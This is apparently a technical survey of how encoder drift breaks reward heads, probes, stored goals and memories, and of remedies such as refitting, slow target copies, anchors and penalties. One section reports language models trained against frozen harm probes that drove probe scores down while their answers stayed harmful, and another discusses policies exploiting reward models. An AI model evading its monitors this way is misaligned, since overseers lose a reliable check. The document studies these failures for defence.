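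Reward gradients can be part of a stable system when the rewards come from the environment. Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, trained an Atari agent whose encoder receives gradients from both feature prediction and true reward labels. In an ablation on five games, this version did best. Blocking the prediction gradient lowered the scores, adding a reconstruction gradient lowered them slightly, and using features from a separately trained autoencoder was worst. These comparisons don't isolate the contribution of the reward gradient, but they are evidence against always training the encoder separately from the rest of the system. JEDI also takes several precautions against collapse. It applies a stop-gradient to the target features, limits their range, and trains the encoder at 0.3 times the learning rate of the predictor. (MPAIL2's encoder learns at a tenth of the rate of its reward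 network.)

Keeping the task out of the encoder also lets the features serve a new task. MPAIL2 robots that had learned to push a block in one direction reached their best performance in the opposite direction after 60 episodes, compared with 140 when learning from scratch. Transferring only the encoder and predictor, with a new reward network, worked about as well as transferring everything.

### Keeping up with a moving reward

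Han and colleagues also measured how fast the inferred reward changed. They scored one fixed set of transitions with checkpoints 25 training iterations apart and calculated

1 − ρ

where ρ is the rank correlation between the two sets of rewards. A result of 0 means that the order stayed the same. The reward changed quickly early in training and then settled. This measure covers the whole path from observation to reward, so it includes drift in the features, changes in the reward network and any genuine improvement in the reward.

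A changing reward also makes the policy stale, because the policy learned from earlier versions of it. The planner depends less on the past, since it searches for a new plan with the current reward at every step. Han and colleagues compared the two by running the same checkpoints with the planner and with the policy alone:

| Training iteration | Success with the planner | Success with the policy alone |
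|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 22% |
| 200 | 70% | 36% |
| 300 | 41% | 34% |
| 400 | 36% | 58% |
| 500 | 34% | 63% |

The faster the reward changed, the further the policy's plans fell behind the best plan under the current reward, while the planner's plans stayed closer to the best. Once the reward settled, the policy caught up with the planner and then overtook it. The reward still agreed with the true results about as well as before, so Han and colleagues attribute the planner's decline to its search, which averages several good plans and can produce a worse one. The figures average five runs that varied widely, but the planner had an early advantage in every run.

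An agent whose reward is changing therefore benefits from planning, at least until the reward settles. It also seems to need older experience to train on. In one variant of MPAIL2, the reward, value and policy networks trained only on recent experience. On the block-pushing task with camera images, this variant's success rate never exceeded 4%, while the standard version scored between 73% and 82% across checkpoints. Han and colleagues think the reward network adapted too closely to the robot's latest behaviour, although the value and policy networks also had less varied data.

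Correlation with task progress is a weaker check on a learned reward than it appears. On a real robot, Han and colleagues found that the reward was higher when the block ended closer to its goal. But untrained reward networks correlated about as strongly, because almost any function of the camera image changes with the block's position. The sign of the correlation was correct for every trained checkpoint but random for the untrained networks. A test of a learned reward should therefore include a few untrained heads for comparison.

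### Letting the reward read the policy's features

Language models trained on human feedback usually have a fixed reward model, and as the policy changes, it produces more text on which that reward model is unreliable. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, argue that the reward model should follow these changes by using the policy's own features. They sorted responses by hand and found that the policy's last-layer features differed between responses that exploited the reward model and normal ones. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting responses, 0.75 among normal responses, and 0.45 between the two groups.

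Their method, R2M, starts with an ordinary reward model, in which a language model turns the prompt and response into a vector H and a head converts H into a reward. R2M adds a small attention module that extracts a second vector, Ĥ, from the policy's features. The head then reads a mixture of the two:

ω H + (1 − ω) Ĥ

The weight ω falls from 1 to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the model, over roughly the first 40% of training. After each policy update, the attention module and the head train again. For each prompt, the response with the highest current reward serves as the preferred example and the one with the lowest as the rejected example. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between rewards. This retraining requires no new human labels.

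Huang and colleagues tested R2M on Llama-3-8B with several alternatives. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2:

| Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Original, fixed | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| Original, with its head retrained during the run | 31.8% | 31.0% |
| Reads the policy's features, with no training | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| R2M with noise in place of the policy's features | 26.4% | 25.4% |
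| R2M | 38.2% | 34.5% |

In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues summarise the third row as "frozen feedback degrades performance". "Frozen" refers to the reward model, while the policy's features kept changing. The attention module had never been trained on those features, so it is unsurprising that they helped no more than noise. The result supports training the attention module along with the features, and it fits Chu's finding that a fixed network did worse on evolving features than on frozen ones. It is not evidence against a frozen encoder, because the fully fixed reward model in the first row did better than the version with untrained feedback. On a summarisation task the gap was much larger, at 75.3% to 50.6%.

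R2M never changes the language model that produces H, and it always gives H at least 60% of the weight in the mixture. This ties the reward to a representation that the policy cannot alter, although the head that reads the mixture can change.

The training pairs constrain R2M less than the rewards constrain TD-MPC2, because R2M's own scores decide which response is better. If R2M gives the highest score to a flattering but wrong answer, the next update will strengthen that preference. This did not seem to happen on a large scale in the experiments. On 1,024 held-out labelled pairs, the Llama version of R2M reached 78.6% accuracy after training, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model.

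The policy might also get more reward by changing its features instead of its answers. Prasad and colleagues avoided this problem with a frozen copy. R2M limits it by passing no gradient from the reward through the policy's features. The policy also learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so raising all their rewards equally brings no benefit. But a change in the features that favours one style of response could still be rewarded. Regularly scoring a set of human-labelled pairs during training would help reveal this, because the labels don't depend on either model's features.

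## Refitting the head and re-encoding the goals

An engineer can use labelled examples to repair a reward as well as test it. After the encoder changes, the engineer can pass the saved inputs through the new version and fit a new head to the old labels. Joint training does this continuously, while refitting happens at chosen moments, so it also suits probes, stored goals and thresholds that no training loop updates.

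### The procedure

The repair depends on having kept the raw goal images, demonstrations and labelled examples, not only their vectors. After each encoder update, the engineer should:

1. Encode every saved input again, including the goal images and demonstrations.
2. Recompute the normaliser, which is the set of averages and standard deviations that rescale the features before the head reads them.
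3. Fit the head to the new features and test it on labelled inputs that took no part in the fitting.
4. Reset the thresholds using the new head's scores or the new distances to the goal.
5. Recompute any rewards stored in the replay buffer.
6. Put the encoder, normaliser, head, goals and thresholds into use together, under one version number.

The order matters because a new normaliser changes the head's inputs, and a new head changes the scores on which a threshold depends.

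Recomputing the normaliser requires the same mix of inputs as before. If the original averages came from both upright and spilled cups, recomputing them from upright cups alone will shift the scores even if the encoder has not changed. Shire and Kim likewise found that recomputing a probe's normaliser was valid only with a matching mix of classes.

Resetting a threshold is easier because it can work without new labels. Shire and Kim scored saved benign prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, this returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The saved prompts have to be benign, because ten harmful ones mistakenly included among 1,000 could raise a 1% threshold into the range of harmful prompts' scores. For a goal embedding, the engineer can choose a new distance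 threshold that accepts the saved pictures of success and rejects the near misses.

The last step prevents a new encoder from running with an old head. *WeSearch* (2026) describes this practice in WeChat's search engine. Its engineers rebuild the index only when they choose a new model for release, not after every training update. They recompute the document groups and compressed document codes, check them, and release everything as one consistent version. Until the next release, new documents go through the encoder already in use.

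### What a refresh costs

Suppose an agent has 5,000 labelled examples, 20 goal images and a memory of one million past observations. *Prompt-Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Non-Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* (2023) reports that building an index of one million Wikipedia passages took about half an hour, which gives a realistic speed of roughly 550 passages a second. At that speed, re-encoding the examples and goals would take about nine seconds, and re-encoding the memory would take about half an hour.

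Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, worked out the cost relative to training for a language model that looks up documents before it answers. The encoder that finds the documents trains along with the language model, so the stored document vectors go stale. If the system re-encodes all N documents every R training steps, the extra computation is

N · P_enc / (4 · B · K · P_LM · R)

as a fraction of the language model's training. Here B is the number of questions per step, K is the number of documents the model reads for each, and P_enc and P_LM are the numbers of weights in the encoder and the language model. The 4 accounts for the additional work of training compared with simply running a network. With 37 million documents, 64 questions, 20 documents per question, an encoder 25 times smaller than the language model and a refresh every 1,000 steps, the overhead is about 30%.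 With 5,000 labelled examples in place of the documents, it would be 0.004%.

How often a refresh pays depends on how quickly staleness does harm. Let a refresh take c hours, and suppose that each hour of age makes training less efficient by a further fraction a. With a refresh every T hours, the average share of time lost is

c/T + aT/2

The first term is the cost of refreshing and the second is the cost of staleness. The sum is smallest when

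T = √(2c/a)

and the loss is then √(2ac). The table uses a = 0.01, so features ten hours old make training 10% less efficient.

| Stored items | Time per refresh | Best interval | Time lost at that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9 seconds | 42 minutes | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 30 minutes | 10 hours | 10% |
| 37 million | 18.5 hours | 61 hours | 61% |

Refreshing the million items every hour would lose about 50% of the time, almost all of it to encoding. An engineer can estimate *a* by comparing training runs whose stored vectors have different ages. Retrieval research gives some evidence that outdated vectors do harm. *Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering* (2021) says that the developers of REALM, an early system of this kind, reported better results with more frequent refreshes.

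The formula is less suitable for a reward head or a goal, because staleness can suddenly reverse a preference. The bound on movement gives a separate limit on the refresh interval. In the cup example, the features must move by at least 0.22 to swap the ranking of the two cups, so if no input's features move by more than 0.02 an hour, a refresh within 11 hours is soon enough. The engineer should use the shorter of this interval and the one from the formula. If the encoder changes only in scheduled updates, the simplest rule is to refresh the head and goals after every update, before the agent acts on the new features.

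One way to save computation with a large memory is to use the stale vectors only to make a shortlist. Izacard and colleagues estimate that retrieving ten times as many documents as the language model needs, re-encoding only those, and keeping the best adds about 10% to the computation used in training. This fails once the shortlist misses the right documents. A warning sign is that the best documents after re-encoding come from further and further down the stale ranking.

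A system can also save each new vector as it computes it, so that frequently used items are refreshed first. In a test described in *When the Bill Falls* (2026), this method had re-encoded 26.4% of a collection by the end of a series of queries. Its recall, the share of the right documents it found, was within 0.0023 of that of the new model. But anyone who wants to retire the old vectors must eventually encode every item, so the method only postpones the cost. (Adapters, which translate between old and new features, aim to avoid re-encoding.)

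### Re-embedding an agent's memory

Lillo and Cheney (2026) built TeLAPA, an agent that refreshes its memory at the end of every task, in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*. The agent learns a series of small grid-world tasks, such as fetching an object or unlocking a door, and is later given them again. After learning a task, it makes many slightly altered copies of its policy and stores about 256 that still succeed but behave differently from one another. When a new task arrives, it briefly tests a varied selection of stored policies and starts training from the most promising one.

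TeLAPA compares policies with an encoder that turns the record of an episode into eight numbers. A policy's position is the average of these numbers over its episodes. When the encoder learns from new tasks, the positions of stored policies drift even though the policies don't change, and two policies that once looked different can end up looking alike.

At each task boundary, TeLAPA trains the encoder on old and new episodes, penalising changes to the features of some reference episodes. It then recomputes the normaliser and re-encodes every policy's stored episodes. If too many policies lack stored episodes, it runs those policies on their original tasks to record new ones. Policies that were far enough apart to keep may now be too close together, so TeLAPA finally rebuilds each archive and labels it with the new encoder's version.

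Over 20 runs, TeLAPA had an average success rate of 71%, compared with 51% for a version with a fixed encoder. It also needed fewer steps to reach a good level on a task (3.35 million against 5.59 million). But the advantage depended on the order of the tasks. It shrank to about one percentage point when Lillo and Cheney reversed or scrambled them (90% against 89%, and 93% against 92%), and was 11 points in a longer series. No version changed the encoder and left the stored positions stale, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm that re-encoding prevents. Maintaining the encoder and archives, including training the encoder, took 2.6 hours of a 20-hour run.

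Three of the reward schemes that Kutscher and colleagues tested on the simulated fruit flies described earlier reward a fly for reaching features far from those in a memory of 2,048 vectors. APT re-encodes the whole memory after every update of its encoder, and RE3 does so after every batch of experience. RE3's own encoder is a fixed random network, but its inputs are the policy's features, which keep changing. Proto-RL leaves the old vectors unchanged when the encoder changes, so they become stale.

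A stale memory can give a fly a novelty reward when it has seen nothing new. If an update moves the features of a familiar spot by 0.3 but the stored vectors for that spot stay the same, a fly standing still there is now 0.3 away from its own records. It earns a novelty reward until newer vectors replace them. Re-encoding the memory after each update prevents this, and takes little compute when the memory is small. APT's 245 updates require about 500,000 extra encodings, while the fly makes 50 million decisions during training. The three schemes also differ in how they train their encoders and calculate distance, so we can't tell how much the stale memory matters by comparing the flies' behaviour.

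### Training a language model against its probes

Refitting faces a harder test when the network trains to change the score of the head being refitted. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen studied this case in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They trained probes to detect harmful text from a language model's features, then trained the model to lower the probes' scores. At each step the model answered a few prompts, and its weights changed to reduce

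average over tokens of max(0, 1 + w · φ_t + b) + β · KL

where φ_t is the feature vector of one token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. A score w · φ_t + b above zero marks a token as harmful. The first term pushes scores down until they reach −1 and then stops. The KL term measures how far the model's word predictions on ordinary requests have moved from those of the original model, and β, set to 4 or 16, controls its weight. The gradient passes through the probe into the model, as in the maximising steps described earlier but with the sign reversed. The model can therefore lower its loss by moving its features without writing anything less harmful.

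The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe:

- **Frozen:** the probe stays as it was at the start.
- **Continuously updated:** after each change to the model, the probe trains further from its current weights.
- **Retrained:** after each change, a new probe trains from scratch.

The updated and retrained probes always learned from the same 750 harmful and 750 benign completions, which the current model encoded again. The completions' labels came from an existing dataset, not from the probes. Some runs used a single linear probe, and others used a group of 16 nonlinear probes that flagged a token if any member did.

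The two models were Mistral 7B, which had no training to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused them. From each run, the researchers chose a checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability. The table shows how harmful each checkpoint's answers to 40 new requests were, as rated from 0 to 1 by another language model.

| Probe during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
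|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the answers stayed harmful. The features of harmful and benign text had both moved toward lower probe scores, until the average harmful completion fell below the cutoff. The two kinds of text were still easy to separate, but the old boundary was in the wrong place. The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90° as they followed the features.

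Refitting probably helped because it removes the benefit of shifting the features of benign and harmful text together. The refitted boundary shifts with them, so the harmful text is still on the wrong side. Prasad and colleagues' fixed probes could stay useful because they read a frozen copy of the model, whereas the fixed probe that failed here read features that training could change.

The same method raised the honesty score of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes. The test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. The answers stayed coherent and relevant.

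New linear probes could still detect both harmful text and dishonesty after training. On the chosen checkpoints from the updated runs, they detected harmful text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally. New probes also reached 0.85 to 0.90 for harmful text after training against frozen probes, so the features had moved without losing the information.

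Refitting sometimes recovers less. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a language model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while refitting the probe at each checkpoint limited the fall to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The model might have lost the rest of the information, or this kind of probe might be unable to decode it.

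### Labels that miss the current behaviour

The models trained against updated harm probes rarely learned to refuse, with explicit refusals making up at most 1% of the chosen checkpoints' answers. Many answers turned a harmful request into a harmless one, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken text such as endless repetition or lists of bare numbers. The researchers point out that a probe objective doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. The fixed labels may also have contributed. A probe trained on ordinary harmful and benign completions can't reliably score a page of numbers, and training rewards the model for any such text that happens to score low.

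A refit can't settle such cases, as a small example shows. Suppose a new encoder has a third feature, which is 0 for every labelled cup and 1 for teapots. The upright cup is at (1, 0, 0) and the spilled cup at (0, 1, 0), with rewards of 2 and 1. The head (2, 1, c) fits both labels exactly for any c, but it gives an upright teapot at (1, 0, 1) a reward of 2 + c. A penalty on large weights would set c to 0. Without one, c keeps whatever value it had before the refit. Neither value reflects a judgement about teapots, and testing on more cups would not reveal the problem.

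Labels can also be ambiguous within the cases they cover. If every upright cup in the reference set stands on a blue mat and every spilled one on a red mat, a head can fit the labels using only the mat's colour. Even if the old head used the cup's shape, a refitted one may use the colour instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an extreme example from probes that detect whether a statement is true. For one version of the prompt, a frozen probe and a refitted one both scored 1.000 on validation data of the kind used for fitting. On a different kind of trial, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, which means the refitted probe ranked about 92% of pairs backwards. A refitted head should therefore be tested on cases that break the accidental patterns in its training data, such as upright cups on red mats. The paper cautions that this result doesn't make frozen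 probes better in general.

One way to find gaps is to fit several heads from different random starting weights and compare their rewards on the agent's recent experience. In the teapot example, unpenalised heads would give similar rewards for cups but different rewards for teapots, so a person should label some teapots. The method misses errors that all the heads share, so the person should also label a random sample. Labelling usually takes the most time in a refresh. At one minute each, 100 new labels take 100 minutes, while encoding the 5,000 saved examples takes nine seconds.

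### Why the old head should not supply the labels

Refitting the head achieves nothing if the labels are the old head's scores on the new encoder's features, even though using them would save that time. After the axes swap, a new head trained on those scores fits them exactly with the same weights, (2, 1), so the preference stays reversed.

Scoring the saved inputs with the old encoder and old head together is better, because those scores come from before the drift. After the swap, this refit correctly gives (1, 2). The trouble starts when this happens repeatedly, with each version learning from the one before. Suppose each new head puts a random fraction ε of pairs in the opposite order to its predecessor. After k refits, the share of pairs still in the original order is

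(1 + (1 − 2ε)^k) / 2

With ε = 0.01, agreement with the original labels is 99% after one refit, 83% after 20 and 57% after 100, which is not much better than chance. A test against the previous version would show 99% agreement every time. If each head instead learned from the original labels with the same error rate, it would agree with them on 99% of pairs no matter how many refits came before.

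Real errors are rarely random. If each refit overrates spilled cups by 0.05 relative to upright ones, the error reaches one point after 20 refits and cancels the difference between their scores. When the agent also learns from the reward, it will produce more of whatever the head overrates, and the next refit will use those cases with the head's own high scores as their labels.

If human labels are scarce, keeping the original encoder and head and using them to label inputs for every refit is safer than labeling with the latest pair. The original pair's mistakes remain, but they don't accumulate across versions. New kinds of input that the original encoder fails to represent still need human labels. Some of those labels should be held out of every refit to test each new head on data that no earlier head has influenced.

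## Target networks and other slow copies of the encoder

Refitting repairs a head after the encoder has changed, while a slow copy of the encoder makes the change reach the head gradually. Many learning systems already keep such a copy, usually called a target network. It delays the effect of drift on a reward head or a stored goal but does not prevent it.

### Snapshots and averages

A snapshot takes over all the weights of the online encoder (the one in training) every N updates and stays unchanged in between. An averaged copy moves a small step towards the online encoder after every update:

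target ← (1 − τ) · target + τ · online

With τ = 0.005, each update multiplies the share of any old value in the copy by 0.995. After n updates the share is 0.995ⁿ, which reaches one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.995 ≈ 138

The delay follows from the same formula. Suppose a weight of the online encoder grows by 1 at every update, so that it equals t after update t, and the copy trails it by a constant L. The copy is then at t − L now and was at t − 1 − L one update ago, so

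t − L = (1 − τ)(t − 1 − L) + τt

which gives L = (1 − τ)/τ, or 199 updates for τ = 0.005. The age of a snapshot runs from 0 to N − 1, so one replaced every 399 updates has the same average delay, but it passes on 399 updates' worth of change at once.

Averaging can temporarily remove distinctions between inputs, a problem that snapshots avoid. If a linear encoder suddenly swaps the two axes in the cup example, the averaged copy is an almost equal mix of the old and new encoders 138 updates later. It then maps both cups to almost the same point, (0.5, 0.5). For a while, a head on the copy can hardly distinguish the cups, although the old and new encoders both separate them well.

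*Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula in an agent whose encoder learns to match each observation with one from a few steps later. The copy encodes the later observation during training, but the policy acts on the online encoder's features. This arrangement is common, and the copy protects a reward head from drift only if an engineer connects the head to it.

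### Steadier targets for value learning

DQN, the 2015 agent that learned Atari games from screen images, steadied its value estimates with a target network, a snapshot of the network being trained. It trained each estimate towards the observed reward plus a discounted later estimate. If the same network produced both estimates, every update would also move the target. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the target network's purpose as slowing this movement.

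Suppose a network with one weight w gives a state the value w and the next state the value 2w. The reward is 0 and the discount is 0.9, so the target for the first state is 1.8w. If the network trains only on this step, starting from w = 1, the target is 1.8. Raising w to 1.8 moves the target to 3.24, and the estimates grow without limit even though the true value is 0. If a snapshot of the network computes the target, the target stays at 1.8 until the next copy and then rises to 3.24, so the snapshot alone only slows the growth of the error. Also training on the second state, which leads to no reward, would pull w back towards zero.

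A target network is used for its value estimates, and the features behind them can change freely. TD-MPC2, for example, keeps an averaged copy of its value head but not of its encoder.

### Preventing collapse

Slow copies can also help prevent collapse when a network learns by predicting its own features. BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), passes one view of an image through the online encoder and a small predictor network, which learns to predict an averaged copy's features for another view of the same image. SPR, which adds feature prediction to an Atari agent, and the original TD-MPC also take their targets from averaged copies.

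Early experiments showed that averaging was not essential. BYOL's developers removed it without collapse, as long as the predictor learned fast enough compared with the rest of the network. When they stopped the predictor from learning, accuracy fell to chance. In *BYOL for Audio* (2022), replacing the averaged copy with the current network lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

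Several world models from 2026 use other safeguards to keep the encoder from giving every observation the same features. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and predictor together without an averaged copy or a stop-gradient. They added a penalty to the prediction error. To compute it, they projected the features onto 1,024 random directions and measured how far each projection departed from a standard normal distribution, which identical features cannot match. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) instead trained a second network to infer which action the agent took between two observations. The network cannot do this if all observations have the same features.

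*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that removing LeWorldModel's penalty cut prediction error more than ten-thousandfold, to about 0.000002, because there was nothing left to predict. Planning success on four tasks fell from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 56% to 18%, and 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 attempts, but such a low prediction error is a clear sign of collapse.

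Averaged copies are still in use. *Music-JEPA* (2026) relies on one to prevent collapse, and *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) combines one with several penalties. In the latter, accuracy stayed between 79% and 93% without the averaging but fell to chance without the penalty that keeps the features varied.

A stored goal can become invalid even when training prevents collapse. LeWorldModel's penalty fixes the scale of the features but lets them rotate, as does the bell-shaped distribution in RIG's training. The action-predicting network can also adjust to the new coordinates. Maes and colleagues avoid the problem during planning by keeping the encoder fixed and using it to encode the goal image.

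The surviving features may also be the wrong ones for the task. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a task in which the agent must steer one ball past another. Distance between feature vectors correlated at 0.40 with differences in the other ball's position, but hardly at all with differences in the position of the ball the agent controlled. A goal embedding in that space would give the agent almost no information about where to steer.

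### Keeping stored vectors comparable

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which uses a slow, averaged copy of the encoder to keep stored vectors comparable. The online encoder turns one crop of an image into a query, and the slow copy turns another crop of the same image into a key. Training makes the query more similar to that key than to thousands of keys from other images. Those other keys come from a queue, and each batch adds its own keys and replaces the oldest. The queue therefore holds keys from many versions of the slow copy, which are comparable only if those versions are similar.

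Kaiming He and colleagues tested several averaging rates while keeping the queue at 4,096 keys. They report each rate as a momentum, m = 1 − τ. With 256 images per batch, the oldest keys are about 16 updates old. The middle column, 1 − m¹⁶, gives the fraction of the gap to the online encoder that the copy would close in 16 updates if the online encoder stayed fixed. The accuracies are for a linear classifier trained on the finished features.

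| Momentum m | Distance covered in 16 updates | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Training failed |
| 0.9 | 81% | 55.2% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 57.8% |
| 0.999 | 1.6% | 59.0% |
| 0.9999 | 0.16% | 58.9% |

An older design, the memory bank, keeps one vector for each training image and replaces it when that image next comes up. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) notes that thousands of encoder updates can pass between replacements. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the gap is about 5,000 updates. The memory bank reached 58.0% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for a queue of 65,536 keys, the oldest of which were about 256 updates old.

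MoCo depends on both updating the encoder copy slowly and storing keys briefly, so that the queue discards each key before the copy has changed much. A stored goal, however, may have to remain usable for the agent's whole lifetime.

### The copy ends up where the encoder goes

The averaging formula uses only the current copy and the online encoder, so nothing in it ties the copy to the original features or their meaning. After 10,000 updates with τ = 0.005, the original encoder's share of the copy is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻²¹. The rest comes from later versions of the online encoder. If that encoder settles, the copy converges to it, and if it keeps moving steadily, the copy follows at a constant delay. Lowering τ therefore slows the copy's drift but doesn't limit its eventual size, which depends on the online encoder.

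In this example, the stored goal g = (1, 0) represents the upright cup, and the online encoder's features rotate clockwise by 0.009° per update. The reward is the negative distance to g, measured in the slow copy's features.

| Update | Turn of the online encoder | Turn of the copy | Reward for upright cup | Reward for spilled cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0 | −1.41 |
| 2,500 | 22.5° | 20.7° | −0.36 | −1.14 |
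| 5,000 | 45° | 43.2° | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| 7,500 | 67.5° | 65.7° | −1.08 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 90° | 88.2° | −1.39 | −0.03 |

The preference reverses once the turn passes 45°, which happens at update 5,000 with the online encoder and at update 5,199 with the copy. A copy ten times slower (τ = 0.0005) would delay the reversal until about update 6,900. Only a permanently frozen copy (τ = 0) prevents it.

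Detecting the problem requires a comparison with the original features or labels. Comparing the copy with the online encoder would not reveal it, because the two are never more than 1.8° apart.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes an image encoder with 7 billion weights that drifted in this way even though its training targets came from an averaged copy of itself. The encoder's features for whole images kept improving, but after about 200,000 updates its features for individual patches became less useful for segmentation, the task of labelling each part of an image. By 600,000 updates, many unrelated patches had similar features. The copy could not prevent this because it took on the same changes.

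DINOv3 used an early snapshot of the network to repair much of the damage to its patch features. It added a loss that pulls the similarities between patches back towards those in the snapshot, taken at update 200,000, while leaving the feature vectors themselves free to move. The segmentation score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the snapshot also processed larger images. A snapshot from update 1,000,000 made the results worse because its own patch features had already deteriorated. Smaller networks later trained to imitate the finished network, which stayed fixed, did not have the problem.

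*HERO* (2026), an encoder for images of tumour tissue, likewise uses a frozen checkpoint from update 200,000 as its reference. This does not preserve every property of the features. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the effects depend on network size and the choice of reference, and that matching similarities within an image does not guarantee that features match across views of a scene.

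### When smooth drift is harmless

Slowing the drift is enough when the component that uses the features keeps learning from a reliable signal. Suppose a sudden change in the encoder would shift a predicted reward by one point, and the reward head corrects 10% of its error at every update. If the head uses the online encoder, its error starts at a full point. If it uses an averaged copy with τ = 0.005, the shift arrives gradually and the head corrects for it along the way, so the error never exceeds about 0.04. The policies that Castanet and colleagues trained on a slowly updated encoder benefit in a similar way, because they keep learning from new experience.

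A slowly changing encoder is also enough when stored vectors expire quickly, as in MoCo's queue. But for a fixed reward head, probe, threshold or goal embedding, smooth drift can be more dangerous than a sudden change. No single update looks alarming, and the success rate may fall too gradually for anyone to connect the decline with the encoder.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

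Another approach is to let the features move but give the head a description of them that stays the same. A relative representation describes an input by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor inputs, a₁ to a_K:

r(x) = [cos(φ(x), φ(a₁)), …, cos(φ(x), φ(a_K))]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The system keeps the raw anchors and encodes them with the same encoder as the input. A rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling of the feature space affects both alike, so the angles between them stay the same.

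If the anchors are pictures of the upright cup and the spilled cup, the upright cup's description is (1, 0) and the spilled cup's is (0, 1). A reward head with weights (2, 1) gives them rewards of 2 and 1, and these rewards stay the same if the feature space is rotated by 30° or its axes are swapped. Unlike refitting the head, using anchors requires no labels.

Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, reports a test in which a classifier trained on one image network's features was given another network's features. With ordinary features, the classifier scored 6% on a 20-class task and 0.07% on a 1,000-class task. With relative representations, it scored 81% and 45%, compared with 92% and 79% with its original network. The two networks differed in design, so the change was probably larger than continued training would cause. Still, the drop from 79% to 45% on the harder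 task shows that the differences between real networks are not pure rotations.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because the anchors' features move at every update. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, steadied them by averaging. In Maiorca's version of the formula, each update keeps 99.9% of the old average and adds 0.1% of the new features, which gives a memory of about 1,000 updates. (The formula printed in *R3L* has the two weights the other way round, which would leave almost no averaging.)

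With averaging, rotation causes some reward error while the encoder is moving. At the speed in the goal example, the anchors trail the inputs by about 9°, so the head (2, 1) gives the cups rewards of 1.82 and 1.30 instead of 2 and 1. The error depends on how fast the encoder is moving, not on how far it has turned in total, and it disappears after the encoder stops because the anchors catch up.

Ricciardi and colleagues trained agents to drive a simulated racing car, then combined one agent's encoder with another's controller, the part that chooses actions. When both agents had trained on green grass with different random seeds, the combinations scored 781 on average with their method and 175 with ordinary features. Agents that kept their own encoder scored about 830 with either. Combining a red-grass encoder with a blue-grass controller scored 803 with their method and 22 with ordinary features.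 These experiments joined separately trained agents and did not involve reward heads, so they are only indirect evidence about one encoder that drifts under a fixed head.

The method also made some tasks harder to learn. When the car had to stay below a speed limit, agents with relative representations scored 624 even with their own encoder, while ordinary agents scored 996. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) reports that R3L could not be trained at all on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

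Some feature changes make relative representations unreliable even when training goes well. For example, adding (1, 1) to all features raises the cosine between the two cups from 0 to 0.8, so their rewards become 2.8 and 2.6 and the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Subtracting the anchors' average features before computing cosines would remove the effect of a shift. Using Euclidean distance to the anchors instead of cosine would also remove it, but would make the representation sensitive to rescaling.

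Neither measure works after a general linear change such as stretching. Suppose a tilted cup has features (0.6, −0.8) and a reward of 0.4, less than the spilled cup's 1. If a new encoder triples the first feature of every input, the tilted cup's reward rises to 1.42 while the spilled cup's stays at 1, which reverses the preference.

Cosines also ignore the length of a vector, so inputs at (1, 0) and (3, 0) get the same description. The bare table at (0, 0) gets none because it has no direction. Adding more anchors cannot restore a distinction that the encoder has lost.

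## Penalising changes in the features

Anchors change how a head reads the features and let the encoder move. A penalty instead discourages the movement. The encoder trains on its new task as usual, but its loss gains a term:

new-task loss + λ · (change from a reference version)

With λ = 0 the encoder drifts freely, and as λ grows it behaves more and more like a frozen one.

### Weights, features or outputs

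| What the penalty measures | Formula | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | ‖θ′ − θ‖² | Features that are very sensitive to a few weights |
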